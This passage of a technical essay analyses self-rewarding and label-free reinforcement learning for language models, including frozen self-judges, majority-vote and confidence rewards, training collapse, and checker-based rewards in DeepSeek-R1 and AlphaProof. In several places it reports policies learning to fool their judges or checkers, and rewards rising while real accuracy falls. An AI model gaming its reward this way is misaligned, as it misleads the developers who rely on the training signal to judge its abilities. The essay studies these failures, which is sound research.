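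After three rounds, the weaker model's corrected win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. It reached only 15.9% when a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model chose the preferred answers. This result is close to what the functional-necessity reading predicts, because a model that relied on its own evaluations did better than a similar one with a separate evaluator. But the separate reward model stayed frozen, had learned from other models' outputs, and didn't get the corrections for length and prompt wording. Leaving out any one part of the new method in the last round lowered the win rate by 1 to 2.5 points, so no single part explains the whole gap. Three rounds are also too few to show that the improvement would last.

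Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness either, but on RewardBench, verdicts that both evaluators shared were right more often than the verdicts of either one alone.

### Judges that stay frozen

DPO needs a frozen copy of the starting model as its reference policy. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces SELF-JUDGE, which also uses this copy as the judge. It therefore keeps only two models in memory during training, while the standard method with a separate reward model needs three by the same count.

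The researchers used about 44,000 human comparisons to train Llama 2 7B both to answer prompts and to predict which of two answers people had preferred. They then made two copies of the trained model. One copy became the policy and wrote pairs of answers, while the other stayed frozen and picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers used DPO to update the policy on those choices.

Learning to answer made the model a better judge. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on judging predicted 66.5% of human choices, and one also trained on good answers predicted 68.3%. In a comparison of 13-billion-parameter models, the figure rose from 66.9% to 72.1%. The two skills therefore helped each other, as the self-rewarding approach assumes. But this happened before the policy and judge separated, so it gives no reason to keep updating the judge afterwards.

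Lee and colleagues tested whether a judge has to improve along with the policy by letting the current policy judge its own answers. The starting model won 20.3% of comparisons on the original AlpacaEval. Training raised this to 42.4% with the current policy as the judge and 44.9% with the frozen copy. These figures measure the resulting policies, not the accuracy of the judges, and the 2.5-point difference on 805 questions could easily be chance. Still, the experiment gives no sign that the judge has to improve.

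The policy needed fresh answers from the current model to learn from. The win rate was only 32.0% with answers from the starting model, and 28.6% with the original human comparisons. Similarly, with reward models, comparisons of old answers became less useful as the policy changed.

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-judging", and its judge is also a frozen copy of the initial policy. The copy is frozen to keep the reward stable. It can serve as the judge because language models are often better at recognising good answers than at writing them, and using it ensures that any improvement doesn't come from a stronger model's knowledge.

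The judge in this method checks an answer against one criterion at a time and replies "true" or "false". The method then works out which parts of the answer influenced the verdict. Inside the network, a list of numbers $\mathbf{e}_t$ represents each token. If $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to those numbers, and $r$ is the reward for the whole answer, token $t$ receives

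$$r_t = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{g}_t^\top \mathbf{e}_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathbf{g}_k^\top \mathbf{e}_k/\tau)}\; r$$

where $\tau$ controls how unevenly the reward is spread. If $r = 1$ and one word accounts for 70% of the total weight, that word gets 0.7. The calculation requires access to the judge's weights, which researchers always have when the judge is a copy of their own model.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and compared a frozen copy of it with larger judges. The scores below come from two medical and two scientific benchmarks.

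| Judge during training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| Frozen copy, 1.5 billion | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 45.3 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 43.7 | 34.5 | 56.8 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 | 43.5 |

A judge twenty times the size of the policy improved the results by at most 1.4 points. One likely reason is that every question came with its own rubric, so the judge didn't have to decide what makes a good medical answer. A policy this small may also have been unable to learn much more from any judge.

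These frozen copies get the same results on the five tests as the invented essay writer. They still fail the test of shared origin but pass the test of coupled updating, so reward and policy are partly separate again, even though the researchers call the method self-judging. The original loop differs mainly by replacing the copy after every round, while SELF-JUDGE and Grad2Reward normally keep one copy throughout a training run.

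### New questions for an old judge

A frozen judge can still adapt to the policy if the engineers change what they ask it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on tasks such as deciding what someone in a video feels or intends. When the policy gives several different answers to one question, a frozen copy of the initial policy writes tests that could distinguish between them. "Nice job" could be praise or sarcasm, so one test might be whether the speaker's tone fits the words. The copy then checks the tests against the video. Each answer's score is the share of its supporting tests that came out true minus the share of its opposing tests that did. The highest-scoring answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

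As the policy changes, the copy writes new tests for its latest answers. Ong and colleagues compared this with keeping the first tests throughout training. On a sentiment task with a fixed set of possible answers, new tests raised the score only from 69.4 to 71.7. On PrefEval, which tests whether a model follows a user's stated preferences, the untrained model scored 44.7. Training raised this to 46.6 with the original tests and 77.8 with new ones. They ran each version only once, but the difference on PrefEval is very large.

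These results weaken the last step of the functional-necessity argument. The evaluation had to keep up with the policy's answers, but the evaluator's weights didn't have to change. However, a frozen copy keeps the starting model's misconceptions, and Ong and colleagues warn that their method could entrench them.

Their experiments also include a simpler method, in which a frozen copy of the policy judges the answers directly. They credit this baseline to the original paper on self-rewarding. It scored only 46.7 on PrefEval, but its judge never changes, so the score doesn't show how well the original loop would have done.

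### What the 2026 guarantees cover

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer mathematical guarantees for iterative self-rewarding. They define the reward in round $t$ as the log-probability that the current model gives to an answer:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

The model therefore earns more for answers it was already likely to write. The effect is easiest to see with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If the current model is also the reference policy, the formula gives

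$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and $\beta = 1$. Each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The first answer's probability rises to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96. This happens whether the first answer is right or wrong, and it always remains the more likely of the two.

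The main theorem concerns the same kind of concentration. If $y_T^*(x)$ is the answer that the model finds most likely after $T$ rounds, then with high probability

$$\Pr_x\!\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x) \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\,\right)$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the model is still not confident in its most likely answer. On the right, $n$ is the number of answer pairs in each round, and $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the starting model was. If its most likely answer had a probability of 0.1 on every prompt, $\kappa_0$ would be 10. The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks with every round, so a model that starts out unsure can still become confident. If $nc = 81$, each round divides this term by about 3.2.

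The other two quantities are $c$, the lowest probability that the model gives to its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$, the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. The theorem assumes that both stay above zero throughout training and that the model can represent the ideal result of each update. It covers either a finite set of possible models or a simple linear kind. Fu and colleagues leave full transformers, the networks behind current language models, to future work.

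Even if its assumptions hold, the bound can be uninformative for long answers. If a model gives each token of its favourite answer a probability of 0.9, a 100-token answer has a probability of only about 0.00003. Because of the first term in the brackets, the bound is then informative only if $n$ is well above $1/c$, which is roughly 38,000 pairs. The self-graded rounds with Llama 2 had 3,964 and 6,942 pairs. For a 500-token answer, the requirement would exceed $10^{22}$ pairs.

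Fu and colleagues say their result agrees with the original experiments because performance improved quickly at first and then levelled off. But the two self-graded rounds with Llama 2 raised the win rate by almost the same amount, so they don't show this levelling off.

More importantly, the theorem doesn't cover a judge that writes out its reasoning before grading an answer, because the grade doesn't have to rise with the answer's probability. A model might usually give bland advice but give a higher grade to a rarer, more specific reply. The original loop would then make the specific reply more common, while a log-probability reward would favour the bland one. The theorem is therefore about training a model on its own confidence, which doesn't require a judge.

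## Rewards taken from a model's own confidence

Some methods compute the reward without a judge or a correct answer to compare against. They use the policy's own probabilities, or how often its answers agree with each other, much as people seem to use confidence when nobody tells them whether they were right. This merges reward and policy about as completely as possible, because every update to the policy also changes how it will score its next answers.

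### Voting and certainty

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on contest problems without showing them the answers. The model writes $N$ solutions to a problem, and a script extracts their final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$. The most common answer, $\hat{a}$, then serves as the answer key:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat{a} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

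Each vote used 64 solutions. Suppose 26 of them give 12 as the final answer, 22 give 15, and the rest give other answers. Every solution that gives 12 earns a reward of 1, even if the right answer is 15.

The method raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter maths model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, an American contest with 30 problems. Most other results also improved, though the same model got slightly worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

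Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward a measure called self-certainty. Before writing each token, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Self-certainty is the average distance between these probabilities and the uniform distribution $U$, which treats all tokens as equally likely:

$$\text{self-certainty}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

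Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0, 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 would score 1.61.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 7,500 maths problems with different rewards. Two of the four benchmarks, MATH500 and GSM8K, test mathematics, and the other two test coding.

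| Reward during training | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Known answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, rewarding known answers worked only slightly better than rewarding self-certainty. In coding, self-certainty worked better, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its rewarding the whole solution and not just the last line.

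Some gains of this kind may have little to do with whether the reward is right. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), a single model wrote problems and then solved them, with majority votes as the reward. Its accuracy on a test of linear equations rose from 44.0% to 60.0%, but a reward for correct formatting alone raised it to 55.3%. The votes mattered much more on three-digit multiplication, where accuracy reached 94.8% with them and 82.6% with the format reward.

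### What one round of training does

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse how such rewards change a policy. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which usually come from an answer key.) They start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the same one that DPO rearranges. With a majority-vote reward, it multiplies the probability of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the majority answer has probability $p$, its new probability is

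$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.40 and the correct answer 0.35. The wrong answer's weight becomes $0.40 \times 2.72 = 1.09$, and the total becomes $1.09 + 0.60 = 1.69$. Dividing by the total gives 0.64 for the wrong answer and 0.21 for the correct one. The next round starts from these new probabilities.

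| Answer | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Correct | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| All others | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

The model initially gave a wrong answer slightly more probability than the alternatives. It now gives that answer a fairly high probability, although it has received no new information about the problem.

This calculation measures the KL penalty from the latest policy in each round. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the optimal probability of the wrong answer would stay at 0.64. But a fixed reference would help only if the penalty were strong. At $\beta = 0.005$, which He and colleagues tested, the multiplier is $e^{200}$, so the probability would still rise almost to 1. In their experiments, this penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

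### Checking the convergence theorem

He and colleagues state a theorem that assumes the majority answer never changes and its probability rises at every step. They conclude that this probability converges to 1, with the remaining distance shrinking by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ at each step. The policy would then give only the answer that won the first vote.

The second assumption is too weak for this. A probability that goes 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on rises at every step but never passes 0.60. The proof in the appendix actually uses a stronger assumption, that every update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta_{\min}$ of the distance to that round's best policy. If $\epsilon = 1 - p$ is the remaining distance to certainty, $\alpha = e^{1/\beta}$, and $\eta_k$ is the fraction that update $k$ covers, then

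$$\epsilon_{k+1} = \epsilon_k\left(1 - \eta_k\,\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p_k}{1+(\alpha-1)\,p_k}\right)$$

The proof then bounds the bracket above by $1 - \eta_{\min}(\alpha-1)/\alpha$. This inequality is reversed. If every update covers the same fraction, the bracket is larger than this value and approaches it only as $p$ nears 1. In the example above, where every round reaches its best policy, the bound implies that each round multiplies the distance to certainty by at most 0.37, but the first round multiplies it by 0.59 and the second by 0.47.

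The error is easy to repair. Since $p$ never falls below its starting value $p_0$, the bracket is at most

$$1 - \eta_{\min}\,\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p_0}{1+(\alpha-1)\,p_0}$$

which is less than 1. The probability therefore does converge to 1, only more slowly at first than the theorem states.

The assumption that the majority never changes is more doubtful. It held when He and colleagues trained on four separate problems with 1,024 solutions per vote, but their ordinary runs used only eight solutions per vote. If a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.40 and the correct one with probability 0.35, and the rest of its answers are scattered, the correct answer gets more of the eight votes than the wrong one about 36% of the time. A few lucky votes early in training could therefore decide which answer wins. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*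 (2026) treats the reliability of a vote as varying from prompt to prompt.

Training also turns some wrong majorities into right ones. If it only amplified the first vote on each problem, a trained model could do no better than a majority vote of the untrained one. A vote over 1,024 solutions from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8%, but after training with majority votes, the model's single answers were right 68.1% of the time. (He and colleagues describe this as an AIME result, but 68.1% is the score that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, an easier contest.) The theorem considers one problem in isolation, whereas in a real network, training on one problem also changes the answers to others.

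### Early gains, then collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. One run took its reward from known answers and another from majority votes. At first the majority-vote run matched or beat the known-answer run on three contests. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

They then tried five confidence-based rewards and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of solutions per problem. Nearly all the settings ended in decline. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

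The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of an answer produced very short answers, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. Rewarding low uncertainty per token produced repetitive text. Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly. Self-certainty with a KL penalty didn't collapse in these tests, though it didn't improve much either. He and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their case when they call collapse inevitable.

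*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of late-stage collapse. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems, a 3-billion-parameter model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All its sampled solutions gave the same final answer, so they earned the full reward.

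To see whether training corrects mistakes or only strengthens preferences, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using the average log-probability of its answers as the reward. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training raised its confidence in the answer it already preferred.

The model stayed stable for 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. This may be why the method did so well on the AIME's 30 problems. The model got better at other contest problems even when the researchers picked 32 training problems on which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong.

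*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests considering such gains in terms of whether the errors across a batch have something in common. Errors that push the weights in unrelated directions partly cancel out, while a shared error builds up. According to the paper, the question of when training without labels works is unsettled.

### Why more problems can make it worse

A theorem about one problem can't explain why a model would give the same answer to questions about sugar and wheels. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) attributes the repeated answer to weights shared across problems, since rewarding an answer to one problem makes it more likely on others. It proposes keeping the majority-vote reward but blocking updates from the tokens of the final answer, so that training changes only the reasoning.

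Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, extends the idea to explain why the number of problems matters. In a simplified model, each problem has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone and $v$ is a bias shared by all of them, such as a general preference for +. The coupling $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared bias affects each problem. With $N$ problems, training changes the log-odds at an average rate of

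$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $F$ is the average push from the majority vote, and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all problems. With three votes per problem, $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of +. $F$ has the same sign as the more likely answer.

The first term makes the model more certain of its answer to each problem separately. It gets weaker as $N$ grows, because each problem comes up less often. The second term pushes every problem towards the same answer, and its strength doesn't depend on $N$. If half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, the pushes roughly cancel, but randomness in the votes leaves a small imbalance. This imbalance reinforces itself as long as most problems are undecided, with $p$ between 0.21 and 0.79. Adding problems keeps them undecided for longer,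 which gives the imbalance more time to grow.

In Ding's simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and fairly undecided problems, the change from stability to collapse came at about 536 problems. Doubling $\lambda$ reduces this number to roughly a quarter. In the runs that collapsed, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the reward rose to almost 1.

Ding also trained a small transformer to say whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. With majority-vote rewards, the ordinary version often ended up giving the same answer to every input, and did so more often with more training problems. A second version ran the network twice, once with the two halves of the input swapped, and subtracted one output from the other, which cancels any bias that adds the same amount to both. This version never collapsed to a single answer. When Ding added a shared bias back, the collapses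 returned, and with a strong enough bias they occurred in virtually every run.

Part of this result follows from the design, because a network that has to reverse its answer when the halves are swapped can't answer + to everything. Collapse returned with a stronger bias, which is better evidence for the explanation. Preventing a uniform answer doesn't guarantee accuracy. In another experiment, Ding gave the ordinary network a bonus for keeping its answers balanced between + and −. It stopped giving the same answer everywhere, but its answers began to follow a pattern unrelated to the sums, and accuracy still fell to chance.

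Predictions based on measurements of the networks before training were also no better than predicting collapse every time. Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, so the theory is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of the results with Qwen3.

### A model that checks its own arithmetic

He and colleagues expect more from rewards that they class as external, and they test one in which the model grades its own answers. In the Countdown puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Given 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 19, it could write 7 × 3 − 2. A second prompt then tells the model to check whether the expression uses each number once and reaches the target, and to reply "True" or "False". They train Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 of these puzzles.

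Their description of the reward is ambiguous, but most likely the model's own verdict supplied the reward and a program only measured how often the verdict was right. They compare self-verification with a run trained on the program's scores, which would have been pointless if both had used the program. They also call the self-verification score a proxy reward used during training, and report that the policy tried to exploit the verifier. However, one passage seems to say that the program scored the expressions in every run. It is also unclear whether the verdicts came from the current policy or from a frozen copy.

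He and colleagues class this reward as external, along with rewards from compilers and proof checkers, because checking an expression is much easier than finding one and because the rules of arithmetic stay the same as the model improves. But a compiler's verdict doesn't depend on the policy's weights, whereas a language model can make mistakes when it checks a sum, and further training could change which mistakes it makes. The reward fails the source test if the current policy gave the verdicts, but passes in the same limited sense as the essay writer if a frozen copy gave them.

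The numbers, the target and the rules in the checking prompt give the reward some information from outside the model. A majority vote would give full reward to a policy that answered 0 to every puzzle, but a checker that did the arithmetic correctly would reject that answer unless the target was 0. The reward therefore doesn't have to favour the answer the policy already prefers.

The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the policy learned to produce outputs that the checker wrongly accepted, but then recovered and stayed right more than half the time. The policy's true success rate kept rising, and it did much better than a policy trained with a reward based on log-probability. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

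In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Countdown, with a fixed copy of the same model as the judge. They tried four checking prompts. With the three less explicit prompts, the policy learned to fool the judge. With the most explicit one, its progress closely matched that of a policy rewarded by a program, and both improved by about 20% over the starting model. An explicit prompt was enough to keep the fixed judge reliable on this task.

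### What has to come from outside

Majority voting fails only the source test, as the invented arithmetic model does. Self-certainty also fails the tests for shared weights, shared origin and coupled updating, because the policy's own network computes the score. Yet the two rewards declined at similar speeds, which suggests that these additional failures mattered less than the lack of an external source for the reward.

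Freezing the votes doesn't replace the anchor. In one experiment, He and colleagues collected votes from the starting model on 1,024 problems and then updated the policy 1,024 times without voting again. The policy came to agree completely with the votes, and its accuracy on all three contests fell to zero. Making so many updates from old solutions may have caused some of this drop. Still, fixed votes contain only the starting model's answers, and training on them can't reveal which of those answers are wrong.

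Several newer methods restore some outside evaluation. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the majority vote selects a candidate answer, and a formal proof check determines whether it is rewarded. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check solutions so that a popular wrong answer doesn't keep gaining votes. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) still uses confidence as the reward, but measures it by how likely the policy's answer is under a separate model. The policy can't raise its score just by agreeing with itself, although it could still learn to write whatever is predictable to the other model.

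The majority-vote run on DAPO-17k overtook the run with known answers only briefly, and only a lasting lead would support the functional-necessity reading. All the models in these collapse experiments were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Within that range, though, more capacity didn't help. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model became unstable sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

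## Rewards computed by answer checkers and tests

The small models that learned from their own votes eventually collapsed. The usual alternative is a reward from a program that checks the model's answer against a known correct one. He et al. consider such verifiable rewards central to recent progress in reasoning, and cite DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen3 series as examples. Engineers went back to programmed rewards for these tasks after years of replacing hand-written rewards with learned ones.

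### Three kinds of checker

The simplest checker finds the model's final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and compares it with an answer key. The reasoning doesn't affect the score, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a sound derivation. A model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time when there are four options, but almost never on the AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

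For code, the checker runs the model's program on test inputs. Suppose the task is to identify leap years, and the tests are 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three, but it wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year. Writing tests that catch such errors takes work. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek built tests for several thousand contest problems. A language model wrote programs that generated candidate tests. The researchers used known correct solutions to remove invalid tests, then kept those that exposed faulty solutions.

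Mathematical proofs can have a stricter checker than unit tests. In the formal language Lean, a proof is a data structure that a program called the kernel checks for validity. The kernel's approval covers every case of the theorem, whereas unit tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. But the kernel can't check whether the theorem expresses what its author meant.

### DeepSeek-R1

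DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model, using no human demonstrations of reasoning. Its reward was the sum of an accuracy score, from answer keys and test suites, and a score for using the right format. DeepSeek said it didn't use neural reward models on reasoning tasks because policies tend to hack them in large training runs, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. An answer key doesn't need retraining, since the correct answers stay the same when the policy changes.

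R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. The model wasn't rewarded directly for checking its work, but it learned to do so more often because checking led to more correct answers.

DeepSeek also let the policy move far from its starting point, using a very weak KL penalty and resetting the reference model to the latest policy every 400 steps. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, moving too far from the start made answers worse even as the learned reward rose. R1-Zero's AIME accuracy was still improving after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the contrast is what one would expect if errors in the reward model caused the decline Gao and colleagues saw.

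R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1, the model meant for users, in four stages. The table compares R1-Zero with R1 at each stage. Codeforces is a programming contest site. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for answer length.

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | reinforcement learning with checkers | 77.9% | 1444 | 24.7% |
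| R1, stage 1 | fine-tuning on readable reasoning | 59.0% | 1534 | 50.1% |
| R1, stage 2 | reinforcement learning with program-based rewards | 74.0% | 1687 | 55.8% |
| R1, stage 3 | fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 1746 | 62.1% |
| R1, final | reinforcement learning with checkers and, near the end, preferences | 79.8% | 2029 | 87.6% |

Guo and colleagues used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. In one run with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover R1, suggests that these rewards also came late because they became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

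Most of R1's skill in mathematics was therefore in place before any preference reward. R1-Zero scored higher than the final model on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, with 88.1% against 78.8%. By contrast, the AlpacaEval score, a measure of chat quality, rose by 25.5 points in the final stage. It is unclear how much of that gain came from the preference rewards, because the first 1,300 steps of that stage didn't use them. A language model also judged AlpacaEval, and a different one, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the preferences that trained the helpfulness reward model, so the two sets of judgments may have favored the same qualities.

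### What the clean division achieved

R1-Zero's reward was about as separate from its policy as the counting program was in the diamond game. The evaluator needed almost none of the many learned concepts that the policy needed to solve contest problems. This shows that training with a separate reward can produce strong reasoning when someone can define correctness in advance. It also fits the kludge reading's prediction that a fixed external reward should help wherever one is available.

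This is also consistent with the functional-necessity reading, on which separate evaluators fail only as tasks become more open-ended. But R1 shows that such evaluators can handle tasks well beyond board games and simple sums.

Training with this reward also built on abilities the model already had. DeepSeek's researchers think that pretrained models have much of the potential for reasoning, and their own model's pretraining data contained many mathematical texts and some answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may have worked partly by selecting good ways of reasoning that the model could already produce occasionally.

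### When a model supplies the problems

Training with a checker requires many problems, and people have written a limited number. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, gets most of its problems from a language model. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how this model translated about 1 million ordinary maths problems into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations could be wrong without spoiling the training, because a mistranslated theorem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and the proof checker Lean can verify either result.

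AlphaProof builds a proof one step at a time and receives a reward of −1 for each step, so shorter proofs score higher. Lean determines when the proof is complete. If a step splits the problem into two parts that need 5 and 7 more steps, the remaining score is −7 for the longer part rather than −12 for both. This rewards splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty.

For very hard problems, AlphaProof also trains on variants of the problem, such as simplified or more general versions. Its reward still comes from Lean, not from the majority votes that Zuo and colleagues used, so a wrong answer can't earn reward by being common. AlphaProof solved 43.7% of past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad with 12 hours of search on one Google TPU chip. With training on variants, it solved 58.3%, though this took an average of 500 chip-days per problem.

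At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 out of 42, one point below a gold medal. AlphaProof took two to three days for each solution, far longer than the contestants had. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. In training, a mistranslation only produces a different exercise, but in the contest it could have led to a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

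In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both invent and solve coding problems, starting from a single trivial program. Python checked every answer. For example, a program that returns $x^2 + 1$ gives 10 for the input 3. The model might have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that produces 10 (−3 is also correct), or reconstruct the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

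If the model earned rewards only for right answers, it would do best by inventing trivial problems. The researchers therefore reward it separately for the problems it proposes. If $\bar{r}$ is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, the reward for proposing it is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

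Zhao and colleagues say this favours problems of moderate difficulty, although the formula seems to favour the hardest problem that the model ever solves. Both are right in a sense. Suppose each of $n$ attempts fails independently with probability $q$. The average of $1 - \bar{r}$ is then $q$, but when all the attempts fail, which happens with probability $q^n$, the reward is 0 instead of 1. The expected reward is therefore

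$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{propose}}] = q - q^n$$

With eight attempts, the average reward is highest at $q \approx 0.74$, so the best problem to propose is one the model solves about a quarter of the time. The average reward is 0.65 for such a problem but only 0.29 for one the model solves 5% of the time, because all eight attempts at the harder problem usually fail.

This training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on six maths benchmarks from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the practice problems were about code. Its overall average for maths and coding reached 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on problems selected by people. But that model started from the general version of Qwen2.5, not the coding version. When training on self-invented problems also started from the general version, the average was about 46.8. Self-invented problems also did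 slightly worse than human-selected ones with a Llama model. The results show that a model can supply useful problems for itself, but not that its problems are better than those selected by people.

Rewards for solving and for proposing get different results on the five tests:

| System | Source | Shared weights | Shared origin | Coupled updating | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
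| AlphaProof | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Absolute Zero, solving | pass | pass | pass | pass | depends on a filter |
| Absolute Zero, proposing | partly | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** | depends on a filter |

The reward for proposing problems depends on how well the same network currently solves them, so it changes with every update. This mixes reward and policy in the choice of what to practise. Correctness is still judged separately, because Python checks each attempt, so the model can't earn this reward merely by agreeing with itself.

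### Tasks that a program can't check

A program could check about 55% of the prompts in the main list DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement learning. These came to about 80,000 prompts, including 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Another 66,000 covered general requests such as creative writing, editing and role play. The share of ordinary work that a program could check is probably lower, because DeepSeek chose many of the checkable problems for being easy to mark.

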